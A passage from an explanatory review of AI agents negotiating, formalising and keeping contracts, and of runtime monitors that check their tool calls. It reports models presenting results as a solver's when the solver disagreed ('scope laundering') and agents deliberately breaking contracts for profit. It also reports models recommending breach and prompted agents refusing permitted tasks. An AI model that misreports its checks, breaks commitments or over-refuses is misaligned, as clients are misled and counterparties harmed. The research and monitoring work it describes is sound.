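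Claude reached 83 per cent in the middle column, but answers of that type are hard to trust because the models often presented a result as the solver's when running the code gave a different one. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5 per cent for Qwen (28.6 per cent excluding code that didn't work). A client whose agent reports that it has checked a contract should therefore ask for the solver's own output.

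The translations also contained premises that were not in the original text. One model translated a clause about returning materials on request and added rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the agreement. This was partly because the instructions asked the models to spell out unstated legal assumptions. The solver answers "neither" too often without such assumptions, but a model that supplies them can invent a contract term.

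A wrong translation may also run without any visible error. In a small test of GPT-4, now an old model, Wiles found that three of four translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Two of them put obligations on the wrong people, even though one of these included a code comment with the correct expected result.

Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, looked for such errors in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out terms automatically. They had four models from 2024 each write programs for five legal texts. They drew a Petri net of each text, with the help of two lawyers, and another of each program. They then compared the sequences of events the nets allowed. A program's "fitness" is the share of the legal text's sequences it reproduces in the right order, with the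 same rights and duties at the end.

All four programs for a shipping contract scored a perfect 1, and all four for a meat sale contract scored 0.24. The best program for an energy contract scored 0.04, and the others scored 0. The shipping contract contains only obligations, while the other two also contain powers, which are rights to change the other side's legal position.

The models also had difficulty with powers in a digital currency's terms of service. Three of the four scored 0 because they left out the issuer's power to pause the system, the step that ends every sequence in the lawyers' net. The measure is harsh, since a single omission can reduce the whole score to 0. Still, a party that needed to pause payments during a fraud could not rely on a program that lacked this power, even if the rest of it was correct.

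Omissions were also the most common fault in a much larger test. In *SmartEval*, Goel, Capponi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write 9,000 smart contracts from short specifications. Among the weaker programs, missing logic accounted for 35.3 per cent of the failures and wrong transitions between states for 23.4 per cent. Programs written from simple specifications scored an average of 87.2 out of 100, and those written from complex ones averaged 71.8.

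The generated programs still scored about eight points higher than programs written by human experts. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the model following specifications literally, while experts use their own judgement about design. The scores depend on how closely a program follows its specification, so they can't show whether the specification was what anyone wanted.

Most of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. They are less likely to reduce the disagreement between human readers.

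### The same mistake in every invoice

An agent that rereads a contract before each transaction can make a different mistake each time. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) avoids this by translating the contract once. A language model turns each clause that involves calculations or conditions into a graph of typed steps, such as a pricing formula or a table of price brackets. Another agent tests the graph with invented inputs, and a legal engineer reviews it. After that, a small model only picks the relevant clause and supplies the facts, and an ordinary program calculates the result.

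The test covered four commercial agreements and used 400 invented events based on real traffic. A separate program produced the correct answers, using interpretations supplied by lawyers and other experts. The compiled contracts were right 99.5 per cent of the time, while models that read the full text for each event were right between 58 and 82.8 per cent of the time. The gap was widest for a logistics contract with 76 branches and price brackets, where the compiled version scored 98 per cent and the best model scored 46 per cent. In 71 per cent of their errors, the models applied the wrong condition or value, such as the rate for a lighter shipment. They rarely got the arithmetic wrong.

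The test measures how well the graphs run once people have approved them. It doesn't show how often the first translation is wrong, because Sójka and Kowalczyk have no error rate for individual clauses. They require human review and warn that if the model mistranslates a clause, the mistake recurs in every transaction until somebody corrects it.

The fuel surcharge in the logistics contract shows how easily this could happen. The surcharge is 1 per cent when diesel costs $2.00 a gallon, 22 per cent at $4.10 and 27 per cent at $4.50, and it typically rises by one point for every ten cents. A translator might reasonably replace the surcharge table with a formula that starts at 1 per cent and adds one point per ten cents. The formula gives the correct 22 per cent at $4.10 but only 26 per cent at $4.50. On every shipment at that price, the carrier would lose $10 per $1,000 charged.

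Few people would notice a $10 error, and rerunning the compiled program won't expose it because the answer will be the same. If a model reread the contract each time, its answers would vary, so comparing several runs might reveal a problem. If both parties' agents use the same compiled graph, they will agree on the wrong amount. With a compiled contract, though, whoever finds the mistake can correct it once for all later invoices.

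The seller's clause carries the same risk. If the parties meant working days but the compiled version counts calendar days, the program will repeatedly report a compliant seller in breach on weekend orders.

### Vague standards, missing terms and unwritten agreements

The translator could have found the right answer for the surcharge by reading the table more carefully, but other clauses have no such answer in the text. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom *Metis AI* (2026) quotes, distinguished a legal concept's "core of settled meaning" from its "penumbra of doubt". A lamp with a shattered base is clearly not in good condition and one with a fingerprint on it clearly is, but a lamp with a fine scratch on the underside could be judged either way. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. A duty of "reasonable care" has it too, and Sójka and Kowalczyk's language can't yet express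 such a duty.

Replacing the vague word with a number removes the doubt but changes the deal. If "promptly" becomes "within three days", a seller with the lamp on the shelf may wait until the third day for no reason, and a seller who is snowed in is in breach on the fourth. Under "promptly", a judge could have decided against the first seller and for the second.

Some disputes concern events that no clause mentions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties would hardly expect delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything and can't always describe or verify what they do foresee. They may also leave gaps on purpose, for instance because they expect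 to renegotiate or because raising a subject would reveal something they want to keep private.

Courts and customs supply many of the terms a contract leaves out. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast her with a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes and so ignores the vase.

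A contract logic applies only what the drafter wrote. In the event-based model, a hurricane counts as an event only if the drafter listed it. Otherwise, a seller's agent that has received the money stays culpable until it delivers the peas, even if a hurricane strikes. In CL, an action that no clause forbids is not a breach. In both cases the program returns a definite verdict, which looks the same whether the parties chose it or never considered the question.

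A reader may be able to infer a missing term from the rest of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the term would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. Members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time and lawyers 59 per cent. Six language models averaged 88 per cent and scored almost as well on 119 further contracts.

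However, the models still scored 68 per cent when given only a contract's title, so they owed much of their success to what such contracts usually contain. Among the 119 contracts, they were right 94 per cent of the time when the hidden term followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 60 per cent of the time when it did not. Parties who want unusual terms therefore face a greater risk of error.

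The hidden terms were also terms the parties had thought about and written down. Arbel and Hoffman argue that readers could probably recover many unwritten terms too. That seems plausible for a term the parties forgot to include. But if neither party imagined an event, there may be no intention to recover, and hiding written terms can't test such cases.

When AI agents make a deal, there may be no contract text to translate. Suppose the client's agent asks in a chat, "Can you get it here by Thursday?" The seller's agent replies "Should be fine" and calls a shipping tool with standard delivery selected. The tool's schema, the formal description of the inputs it accepts, has a field for delivery speed but none for a date. A translator must decide whether "Should be fine" is a promise before looking for a formula, and the tool call suggests that it was not. The schema defines exactly what a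 valid request looks like, but not who owes what if the parcel arrives on Friday.

Agents could also write their agreement directly as code. Wiles favours rules that AI systems can execute over rules they must interpret. This removes the translation step, but also the text against which anyone could check the program. If the surcharge formula were the whole contract, nobody could call 26 per cent a mistake, because it would be the price. A person who never read the code would have no better claim to have agreed to 27 per cent than to 26.

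### Templates, judges and second texts

Businesses reuse most of their contract wording, so experts can translate a standard contract by hand and let users change only some parts of it. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) describes this approach for Symboleo, a formal language for contracts. Users make their changes in a restricted form of English that a program can translate automatically. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a language model and an expert work together to turn legal provisions into executable rules. Experts can also check Symboleo that models write unaided, as Zitouni, Anda and colleagues did by hand for 16 types of error in *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024).

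Templates suit a shop that sells every lamp on the same terms. They are less useful when the client's agent proposes a term that the restricted English can't express. When a reviewer decides that "promptly" means three working days, that meaning applies to everyone who uses the template, including people who would have wanted something else.

A contract can name someone to decide whether a vague term applies. The formula keeps "good condition" as an atom, and an inspector marks it true or false. The proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues similarly allow for an appointed expert. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that leaves even more to people. It turns health insurance wording into yes-or-no attributes and rules and finds the relevant passages, but human reviewers decide what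 the plan covers. Human judgment can settle a dispute that a formula can't, but usually only after the seller's agent has had to act.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the judge could be a language model. Their "Choice of Model" clause would specify the model, its version and the way to question it. Both sides could then question the model before signing and see how it would fill the gaps. This would be cheap enough for agents to do on small purchases, but it has several weaknesses:

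- Courts might not enforce the clause.
- The provider may withdraw the model, so the parties need a rule about its successor.
- Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models were wrong on the same five of the 119 contracts.
- A party that dislikes the model's answer may keep quiet to save the deal, so its silence doesn't prove that it agreed.

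Models can also disagree about how to apply a written rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured this disagreement in a panel of judge models and found that uncertainty about the verdicts varied with both the rule and the method of interpretation. A clause that names a model should therefore also specify a method of interpretation, such as reading terms narrowly.

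Another option is to keep two versions of the contract, one for programs and one for people, so that a client can read what its agent has agreed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses this for legislation, where a provision keeps its ordinary text and legal interpretation alongside the code. But the code still has to restate the meaning of the text, so the translation problem remains. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules translate readily and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker.

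The parties must also agree whether the English or the code prevails. An agent can follow the code exactly and still breach the contract if the English prevails, but letting the code prevail may bind people to terms they can't read.

Reviewers can look for differences between a formula and the original wording by translating the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates a check of this kind. A language model translates a rule into logic, turns the formula back into English without seeing the original, and translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The researchers tested this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas. Between 45 and 67 per cent passed at first, depending on the model and the subject. After a model identified and repaired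 the faulty step, between 79 and 95 per cent passed.

Passing is good evidence of a faithful translation, but it isn't proof. An automatic comparison of the English versions still found serious differences in about 16 per cent of the rules that passed, although that comparison is also fallible. One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. She or he rated 13 of the 14 that had passed as faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that had failed, so reviewers would spend much of their time on false alarms. The rules that were hard to repair often involved exceptions or thresholds that depended on another value, both of which are very common in sales contracts.

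The check can't detect a condition missing from the first formula, because the English version and the second formula will lack it too. Vague words also pass. If the translator keeps "promptly" as an atom, the word reappears in the English version and the two formulas match, even though nobody has decided how long the seller has.

Wang and colleagues propose asking a lawyer to make that decision. A solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer from "neither" to a yes or a no, and the lawyer would accept or reject them. For the lamp, the only question left might be whether Tuesday is prompt for an order paid on Friday. The lawyer would not have to read the whole contract, but two agents can agree on a sale in seconds, and the parcel may have left before the lawyer answers.

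## Do AI agents make contracts that can be kept, and do they keep them?

Even if every clause has one agreed meaning, a contract may require something that a participant can't reliably do or later prefers not to do. The tools for finding conflicts only partly address the first problem. An SMT solver accepts a set of clauses if at least one course of events satisfies them all, however unlikely that course is. For example, if a seller's agent promises two-day delivery through a courier that manages this half the time, the solver accepts the promise even though the agent will break it on about half of its orders.

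*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents sign contracts like this and how often they break contracts they could keep. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer's agent and a caterer's agent negotiate in ordinary English over pizzas, pastas and soups, with up to 50 rounds to settle prices, quantities and payments. The contract runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even weeks. After signing, the agents can't talk, renegotiate or give refunds.

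Only the customer knows its $200 budget and what each dish is worth to it, and only the caterer knows its costs and supply risks. Six environments combine three levels of randomness with two levels of wealth, which here means how much the customer values the dishes and how much money the caterer starts with. Without randomness, prices are fixed and every order arrives in full. At the highest level of randomness, prices change from week to week, leftover ingredients may spoil, and as little as half of an order may arrive, although the caterer pays for all of it.

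### How likely a contract is to be kept

Sajja and colleagues replace the solver's yes-or-no answer with a probability. If C stands for the clauses and π for the way the participants act, P_sat(π, C) is the probability that the resulting trace satisfies C. They count a contract as satisfiable if this probability is at least 95 per cent. The probability depends on how the participants act, since a careless caterer could break any contract. They therefore assume a caterer that seeks profit but puts reliability first, and a customer that pays as long as the caterer delivers.

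The payment schedule alone can decide whether a contract passes. In the poorer of the two environments with the most randomness, the caterer starts with $20. Suppose it promises one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each delivery week, which requires two units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato. To be certain of getting two of each, it must order four of each, which costs between $16 and $32 depending on the week's prices. If the customer has paid nothing yet, the caterer can afford this in only three of the eight equally likely price combinations. In the other five, it has to order less and risk getting too few. Even with the best possible orders, it delivers the first week's dishes only about 61 per cent of the time. If the customer pays $12 in week 1, the caterer can always afford enough, and the first delivery is certain. A logic without probabilities can't distinguish these two schedules,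 because everything might arrive under both.

Small risks also add up over five deliveries. If each delivery independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, the contract would only just pass, since the chance of all five succeeding is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951.

To find the probability for a whole contract, the researchers' program works backwards:

1. For the last delivery week, it takes every combination of stock, cash and prices and calculates each possible order's chance of success.
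2. It keeps the most profitable order with at least a 95 per cent chance of completing the contract. If no order reaches 95 per cent, it keeps the most reliable one.
3. It repeats this for the week before, using the results for the later week, until it reaches the start.

The caterer can order from 0 to 12 units of each of three ingredients, which gives 13³ = 2,197 possible orders in each situation. Sajja and colleagues limited orders and stock to keep the calculation manageable. A supplier with hundreds of products would probably need an approximation.

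### What the agents agreed to

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing and every environment. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. A language model then translated the contracts into formulas, and a manual check found no mistakes in the 159 final versions. These translations were easier than most of those described above because the agents had to state every price, quantity and payment.

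Only 77.4 per cent of the contracts met the 95 per cent threshold, and 15.1 per cent left at least one side worse off than without a deal. These problems were concentrated in the two environments with the most randomness. In the poorer of the two, only three of the nine pairings reached deals that benefited both sides.

The margin there is thin because the four units of each ingredient needed to guarantee the first delivery cost $24 on average, while the customer values the three dishes at $21. Profitable contracts still exist because leftover ingredients make later weeks cheaper. A simple program found some by starting with an ambitious target and lowering it as the deadline approached, without either side revealing its private information.

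Ordinary checks would have caught some of the agents' mistakes. Of the 1,403 contracts they proposed along the way, 45 contained inconsistent arithmetic, which a solver would detect at once, and so did four of the final contracts. The agents also made 160 proposals that exceeded the customer's budget, including five of the 45 with inconsistent arithmetic. Only the customer's agent can check for that, because the budget is secret, and only the caterer's agent can calculate the probability of delivery. A customer's agent that wants a reliable promise therefore has to trust what the caterer reports about its supply, or ask for a clause that compensates the customer if the goods don't come.

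None of the agreed contracts contained an optional clause for shortfalls. Such a clause could have let the caterer substitute other dishes or make up the missing ones the next week, or let the customer deduct their price. Sajja and colleagues calculate that these clauses can make contracts more valuable at the same level of reliability. A contract logic makes the omission easy to see, because a program could list every duty without a reparation and prompt the drafter to specify what happens if, say, the tomatoes don't arrive. Without the probabilities, the program could not identify which remedy is worth having. When the researchers advised the agents to consider contingency clauses, the agents added them, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable.

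### Breaking contracts by choice

To study performance separately, the researchers gave new agents 180 ready-made contracts. The agents' partners were programs that kept the contract for as long as the other side did. The instructions asked each agent to maximise its own return and did not tell it to keep the contract. The table shows how often each model was the first to break it, and why:

| Role | Model | Games with a breach | Deliberate | Poor planning | Misread terms |
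|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

The last three columns are shares of the breaches that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, could classify from the agents' recorded reasoning. These shares are rougher than the breach rates. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the customer, 63 of its 162 breaches came with no usable reasoning.

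GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, and it earned about $22 more per contract on average than a program that paid in full. Although it breached the contract in 90 per cent of games, it made most of the earlier payments, so it complied in 83 per cent of the weeks in which it owed money to a caterer that had kept its side.

The difficulty of the contracts does not explain these rates. A customer only has to hand over money, and the classifier attributed none of the customers' breaches to poor planning. In the environments with randomness, the agents broke contracts about as often when the probability of satisfying them was 95 per cent as when it was 55 per cent, and clauses that excused shortfalls didn't reduce breaches. When a program that followed the reliable policy played the caterer, it broke only 2.8 per cent of the same contracts. That is fewer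 than the probabilities of satisfying them would suggest, perhaps because the main runs used a single set of random draws. But skill did matter for some caterers. About two thirds of Gemini's breaches in that role came from running out of ingredients or cash, or from acting against its own plan.

A contract logic can't prevent a deliberate breach. The customer can withhold the last payment even when the clauses are consistent, the customer has the money, and the logic correctly identifies who is at fault. Changing the order of events only gives the other party the same temptation. If the customer paid everything before the last delivery, the caterer could keep the money and skip that delivery. The seller's agent has this opportunity in the three-agent sale, where the money is transferred before the lamp.

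Wording that makes no difference to the logic can also affect behaviour. Sajja and colleagues rewrote a catering contract as a hotel cleaning contract, with amounts a hundred times larger, and as an AI hosting contract, with amounts a thousand times larger. The choices and probabilities stayed the same. Across both roles and several kinds of partner, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32 per cent of catering games, 44 per cent of cleaning games and 57 per cent of hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58 per cent in catering to 70 per cent in hosting, while Gemini's hardly changed. Because the story and the amounts changed together, either could explain the differences.

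Models differ just as sharply when they advise somebody else. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, GPT-5 recommended breaking a contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time, on economically identical facts. Arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, because all the models correctly calculated that a breach would pay from about $2,001. They also seemed readier to recommend a breach when the contract fixed the damages in advance, as people are. Fixed damages are a typical reparation in contract logics, so a drafter who adds them to keep the contract working after a breach may make a breach more likely.

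### What changes when agents have a reason to comply

The main caveat about ContractSim is that the researchers instructed the caterer's agent, "Aim to perform the contract in a way that maximizes your profit." The agent also had no court, reputation or future business to consider. An agent that broke the contract for money was arguably doing what the researchers had asked. The breach rates therefore don't predict how often a shop's agent would cheat customers if the shop wanted it to be honest. But they show that these models often broke a contract when told to seek profit.

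In further runs, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side had broken it first, or one warning that the agent might lose future contracts if it committed a breach. Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. A general instruction to plan ahead had no significant effect.

Repeated dealing also gives a purely selfish agent a reason to comply. Let R be the return from one contract when both sides keep it, T the return from breaking it while the other side complies, and P the return when neither complies. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives each contract relative to the one before. If a single breach ends cooperation for good, keeping every contract is worth R/(1 − δ), and breaking the first is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

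δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The customer's remaining money and food were worth an average of about $344 for a program that complied, $366 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $200 with no trade. The threshold is then roughly 22/166, or 13 per cent, so even a customer that cared little about its next contract would do better to pay. The argument assumes that every breach is detected and that the same two participants meet again. These assumptions may not hold for a shopping agent that buys one lamp from a shop it will never use again.

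In the single contracts that the researchers simulated, honesty lowered the agents' returns. With both added sentences, the agents' returns as customers fell towards those of the program that complied, and their returns as caterers fell well below the program's. A principal could therefore earn more by leaving out the instruction to comply, and the other side normally can't see an agent's instructions. Even agents that are told to comply still breach too often for a seller to ship expensive goods on a promise alone.

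Other experiments give very different rates of promise-breaking, partly because they define a promise differently. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models playing six simple games broke a public promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. However, the researchers had assigned the promises and covered every possible combination, including promises that a sensible player would never make. Some of the broken promises also left the group as a whole no worse off. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the models made their own promises. A Qwen model broke 13.3 per cent of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model.

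### Contracts as code and as conversation

In ContractSim, nothing happens automatically when an agent breaks a promise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that a program carries out. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and both also get two green chips for the start and finish. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

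The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but can refuse when the time comes. On average, the six models failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises. Haiku 4.5 failed to honour 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B 94 per cent.

Before play, the agents could also negotiate a binding contract that listed the squares each would pay for. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into a structured list, both players confirmed it, and a program moved the chips whenever a player entered a listed square. In another, the conversation itself served as the contract, and a judge model reread it at every move to decide whether it covered the square being entered.

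The comparison is clearest on the 20 boards where each player needs exactly two chips from the other. Both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with the coded contract and 61 per cent with no contract, but only 46 per cent with a contract made through conversation in ordinary language.

The difference came from how often the players arranged more help during play. They usually needed to, because the contracts covered about 2.6 squares per game on average and the two players together needed four chips. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game with coded contracts, but only 1.4 with conversations. Players who declined to trade cited the existing contract as a reason 74 per cent of the time with coded contracts and 94 per cent with conversations. Those with conversations apparently believed they had settled more than they had. Mistakes by the judge don't seem to explain the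 difference. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved. This check doesn't cover moves it wrongly rejected, but the contracts covered about the same number of squares in both versions.

The experiment doesn't show that code itself made the difference, because only players with coded contracts saw a short list of the terms and had to confirm it. A plain list in English might have worked as well. The players were also older models, each playing against a copy of itself under instructions to be selfish, and most played each board only once with each type of contract.

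A check for agreement would have caught the missing squares, because a contract that covers too few squares doesn't meet both players' goals. A program could compare the promised chips with every route across such a small board almost instantly, and could also test the players' claims. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red player offered a red chip for a blue square. The blue player noticed the mistake but then threatened to finish alone, which was impossible on that board.

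Automatic transfers helped most when one player didn't keep its promises. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on the boards where each needed the other. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 scored 0 on average when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. With the coded contract it scored 54 and 48.5, because the program moved Qwen's chips without a further decision from Qwen. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports a similar pattern in four other games that tempt players to act selfishly. Average performance was 0.072 with no mechanism for cooperation, 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly and 0.801 when they could make contracts. Showing players a partner's recent record raised it only to 0.321.

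## How can a contract be checked or enforced while an agent acts?

A program could move Qwen's chips because it controlled the whole board. A contract for a lamp is harder to enforce because no program has that control over the warehouse. Usually, a program can only read the trace of an agent's actions as it grows and block some of those actions.

The trace contains the agent's tool calls, their results, and the messages the agent sends and receives, but it doesn't record what physically happens to the lamp. If the seller's agent calls a shipping tool and gets a tracking number, the trace shows that a label exists, but only a later record from the courier shows that a parcel moved. A monitor working for the client normally sees even less, only what the client's agent does and what the other agents tell it, because the seller's tool calls run inside the shop's systems.

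### Which clauses can a trace settle?

While a deal is in progress, a monitor has to work out whether the events so far satisfy a clause and whether later events could change that. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses four verdicts from earlier research on runtime monitoring: satisfied for good, violated for good, satisfied for now and violated for now. How soon a trace can reach a permanent verdict depends on the clause:

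| Clause | Satisfied for good | Violated for good |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent must not charge the card twice | Only when the contract ends | At the second charge |
| The seller's agent must ship eventually | When the parcel leaves | Only when the contract ends |
| The seller's agent must ship within three days | When the parcel leaves in time | When the third day has passed |
| The client's agent may cancel before shipment | When the parcel leaves | When the shop refuses a cancellation, if the trace records refusals |

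Until the parcel ships, a duty to ship it "eventually" is only violated for now, whether on day 3 or day 300, because it could still leave the next day. Azzopardi, Pace and Schapachnik say in *On Observing Contracts* that a duty without a time limit, explicit or implicit, isn't a duty. Their monitor uses an event called *tick* to mark the end of a day or a session. Without such an event, an agent that does nothing adds nothing to the trace, so a monitor that reacts only to actions can't detect that a deadline has passed.

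Permissions are difficult for a different reason. If a bank wrongly stops a customer from closing an account, the account stays open, just as if the customer had never tried. Azzopardi and colleagues therefore record every attempt and whether the system accepted it. If the system rejects an attempt at a permitted action, whoever runs the system has breached the contract.

In their logic, an agent meets a duty by trying to perform it and breaks a ban by trying to do the forbidden thing, even if the system rejects the attempt. A seller's agent that tried to charge the card twice would be in breach even if the client's agent blocked the second charge. Under the two-party rules of Kharraz and colleagues, there would be no violation.

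### AgenticRei: duties that come with a permission

Some current systems still use the vocabulary of deontic logic. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, whose policy language has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and "dispensations", which release an agent from an obligation. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent, and reduces it to a triple of the actor, the action and what the action affects. An engine outside the language model compares the triple with the rules and returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or, if no rule covers the action or the engine has an internal error, DEFAULT-DENY.

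One of their examples is an agent that makes payments for a company:

- The agent must not make high-value payments on its own.
- It may make one if the treasury office has approved it. A priority rule ranks this permission above the ban.
- If it makes such a payment, it must report it to the US financial-crime authority within 15 days.
- It need not report a payment to certain exempt recipients. Another priority rule ranks this waiver above the duty to report.

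Without approval, the engine prohibits the payment. With approval it permits the payment and attaches the duty to report, unless the recipient is exempt.

The seller's shop could handle its fraud alerts the same way, by banning shipping after an alert, permitting it once a fraud officer has cleared the order, and ranking the permission above the ban. Somebody would still have to notice the conflict first, because the system has no tool for finding conflicts in advance.

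AgenticRei helps when wording varies. A ban on reading protected health information automatically covers genetic test results once somebody has classified them as health information. In principle, AgenticRei could also connect "dispatch" with "ship", which the conflict-finding tools treat as unrelated names. Somebody would have to declare that connection first.

Each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent communicating with the engine. Joshi and colleagues support their other claims with worked examples and don't measure how agents behave under such policies. The prototype only simulates the cryptographic check of who signed an approval.

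Whenever the engine permits an action that carries a duty, it issues the duty but doesn't perform it. It adds the duty's text to the result of the permitted call, registers a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes. The agent still has to file the report. In the sale, the shop could let its agent accept an order only with a duty to ship attached. The client might still not get the lamp, but would know that the duty existed and that somebody would hear about a breach.

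### ContrAgent: assumptions and guarantees

In ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about what the agent does. Both are formulas in a temporal logic for finite traces, with no operators for "must" or "may". G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step" and X means "at the next step". The basic statements are tests, such as whether the agent calls a certain tool, how often it has done so, or whether an amount is below a limit.

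For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent makes refunds only within the authorised limit. At each step, the contract has one of three verdicts:

- IDLE: the assumption has failed for good, so the agent is excused.
- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee for good, and the assumption has not failed for good.
- ACTIVE: neither of these has happened. The agent may still have a duty to perform.

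ContrAgent turns the formulas into automata and checks each tool call before it runs. Suppose a guarantee requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the contract fails and ContrAgent blocks the call. It can also redirect the agent to a safer action or refer the matter to a person. The agent receives an explanation, such as a message to check the policy first.

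The seller's duty to ship after payment would be G(paid → F ship). After payment, this contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent of the duty, and the contract becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't ship. A stricter form, G(paid → X ship), requires shipping to be the agent's next action, and ContrAgent rejects any other action. But each step in this logic is an action by the agent, so an agent that takes no action never reaches the next step.

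ContrAgent also checks its contracts for conflicts, but this check can miss the seller's problem. It passes a contract if some trace satisfies all the assumptions and guarantees together. For example, a trace without a fraud alert can satisfy both the duty G(paid → F ship) and the ban G(fraudAlert → G ¬ship), so with no special assumptions the check reports no conflict. If an alert arrives before the money, ContrAgent blocks the shipment and, at the end of the session, reports that the agent failed to ship. The step-by-step search used for CL finds this conflict because it looks at every situation the clauses can produce.

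The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels, with 40 tasks in each. The tasks included both requests that the written procedures allowed and requests that they forbade. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model.

| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Correctly refused forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% | None |
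| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The 32 per cent in the first row is weak evidence of how well the agent obeys rules, because it hadn't been shown them. Compared with an agent that had the rules in its prompt, ContrAgent improved correct refusals by only four percentage points but raised completed tasks by 26. The prompted agent refused too often, especially when there were more rules. With a weaker model, prompting gave correct refusals in only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 98 per cent. But ContrAgent completed fewer permitted tasks, because blocking forbidden calls doesn't help a model find the right ones.

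In a replay of 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the procedures, ContrAgent caught about three quarters of them. It nearly always read the tool calls correctly, so most of the misses came from rules that the contracts didn't cover.

In a further test, the verdict depended heavily on which rules were counted. On another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome four times out of four in 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the field, but it broke at least one procedural rule in every one of those tasks. The main violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. With this rule excluded, it completed between 19 and 59 per cent of tasks reliably and without a violation. A client would probably care less about that rule than about a missing refund, but a monitor that only counts violations gives both equal weight.

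### Five general rules on recorded runs

ContrAgent's contracts came from the procedures for each task. A shop would find it cheaper to use a few general rules for every agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five, covering destructive actions such as deletion, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. Each rule requires approval before the action. The one for destructive actions is:

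□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

Here □ means "always", ∀a means "for every action a" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The language is metric first-order temporal logic, where "metric" means a rule can include time limits.

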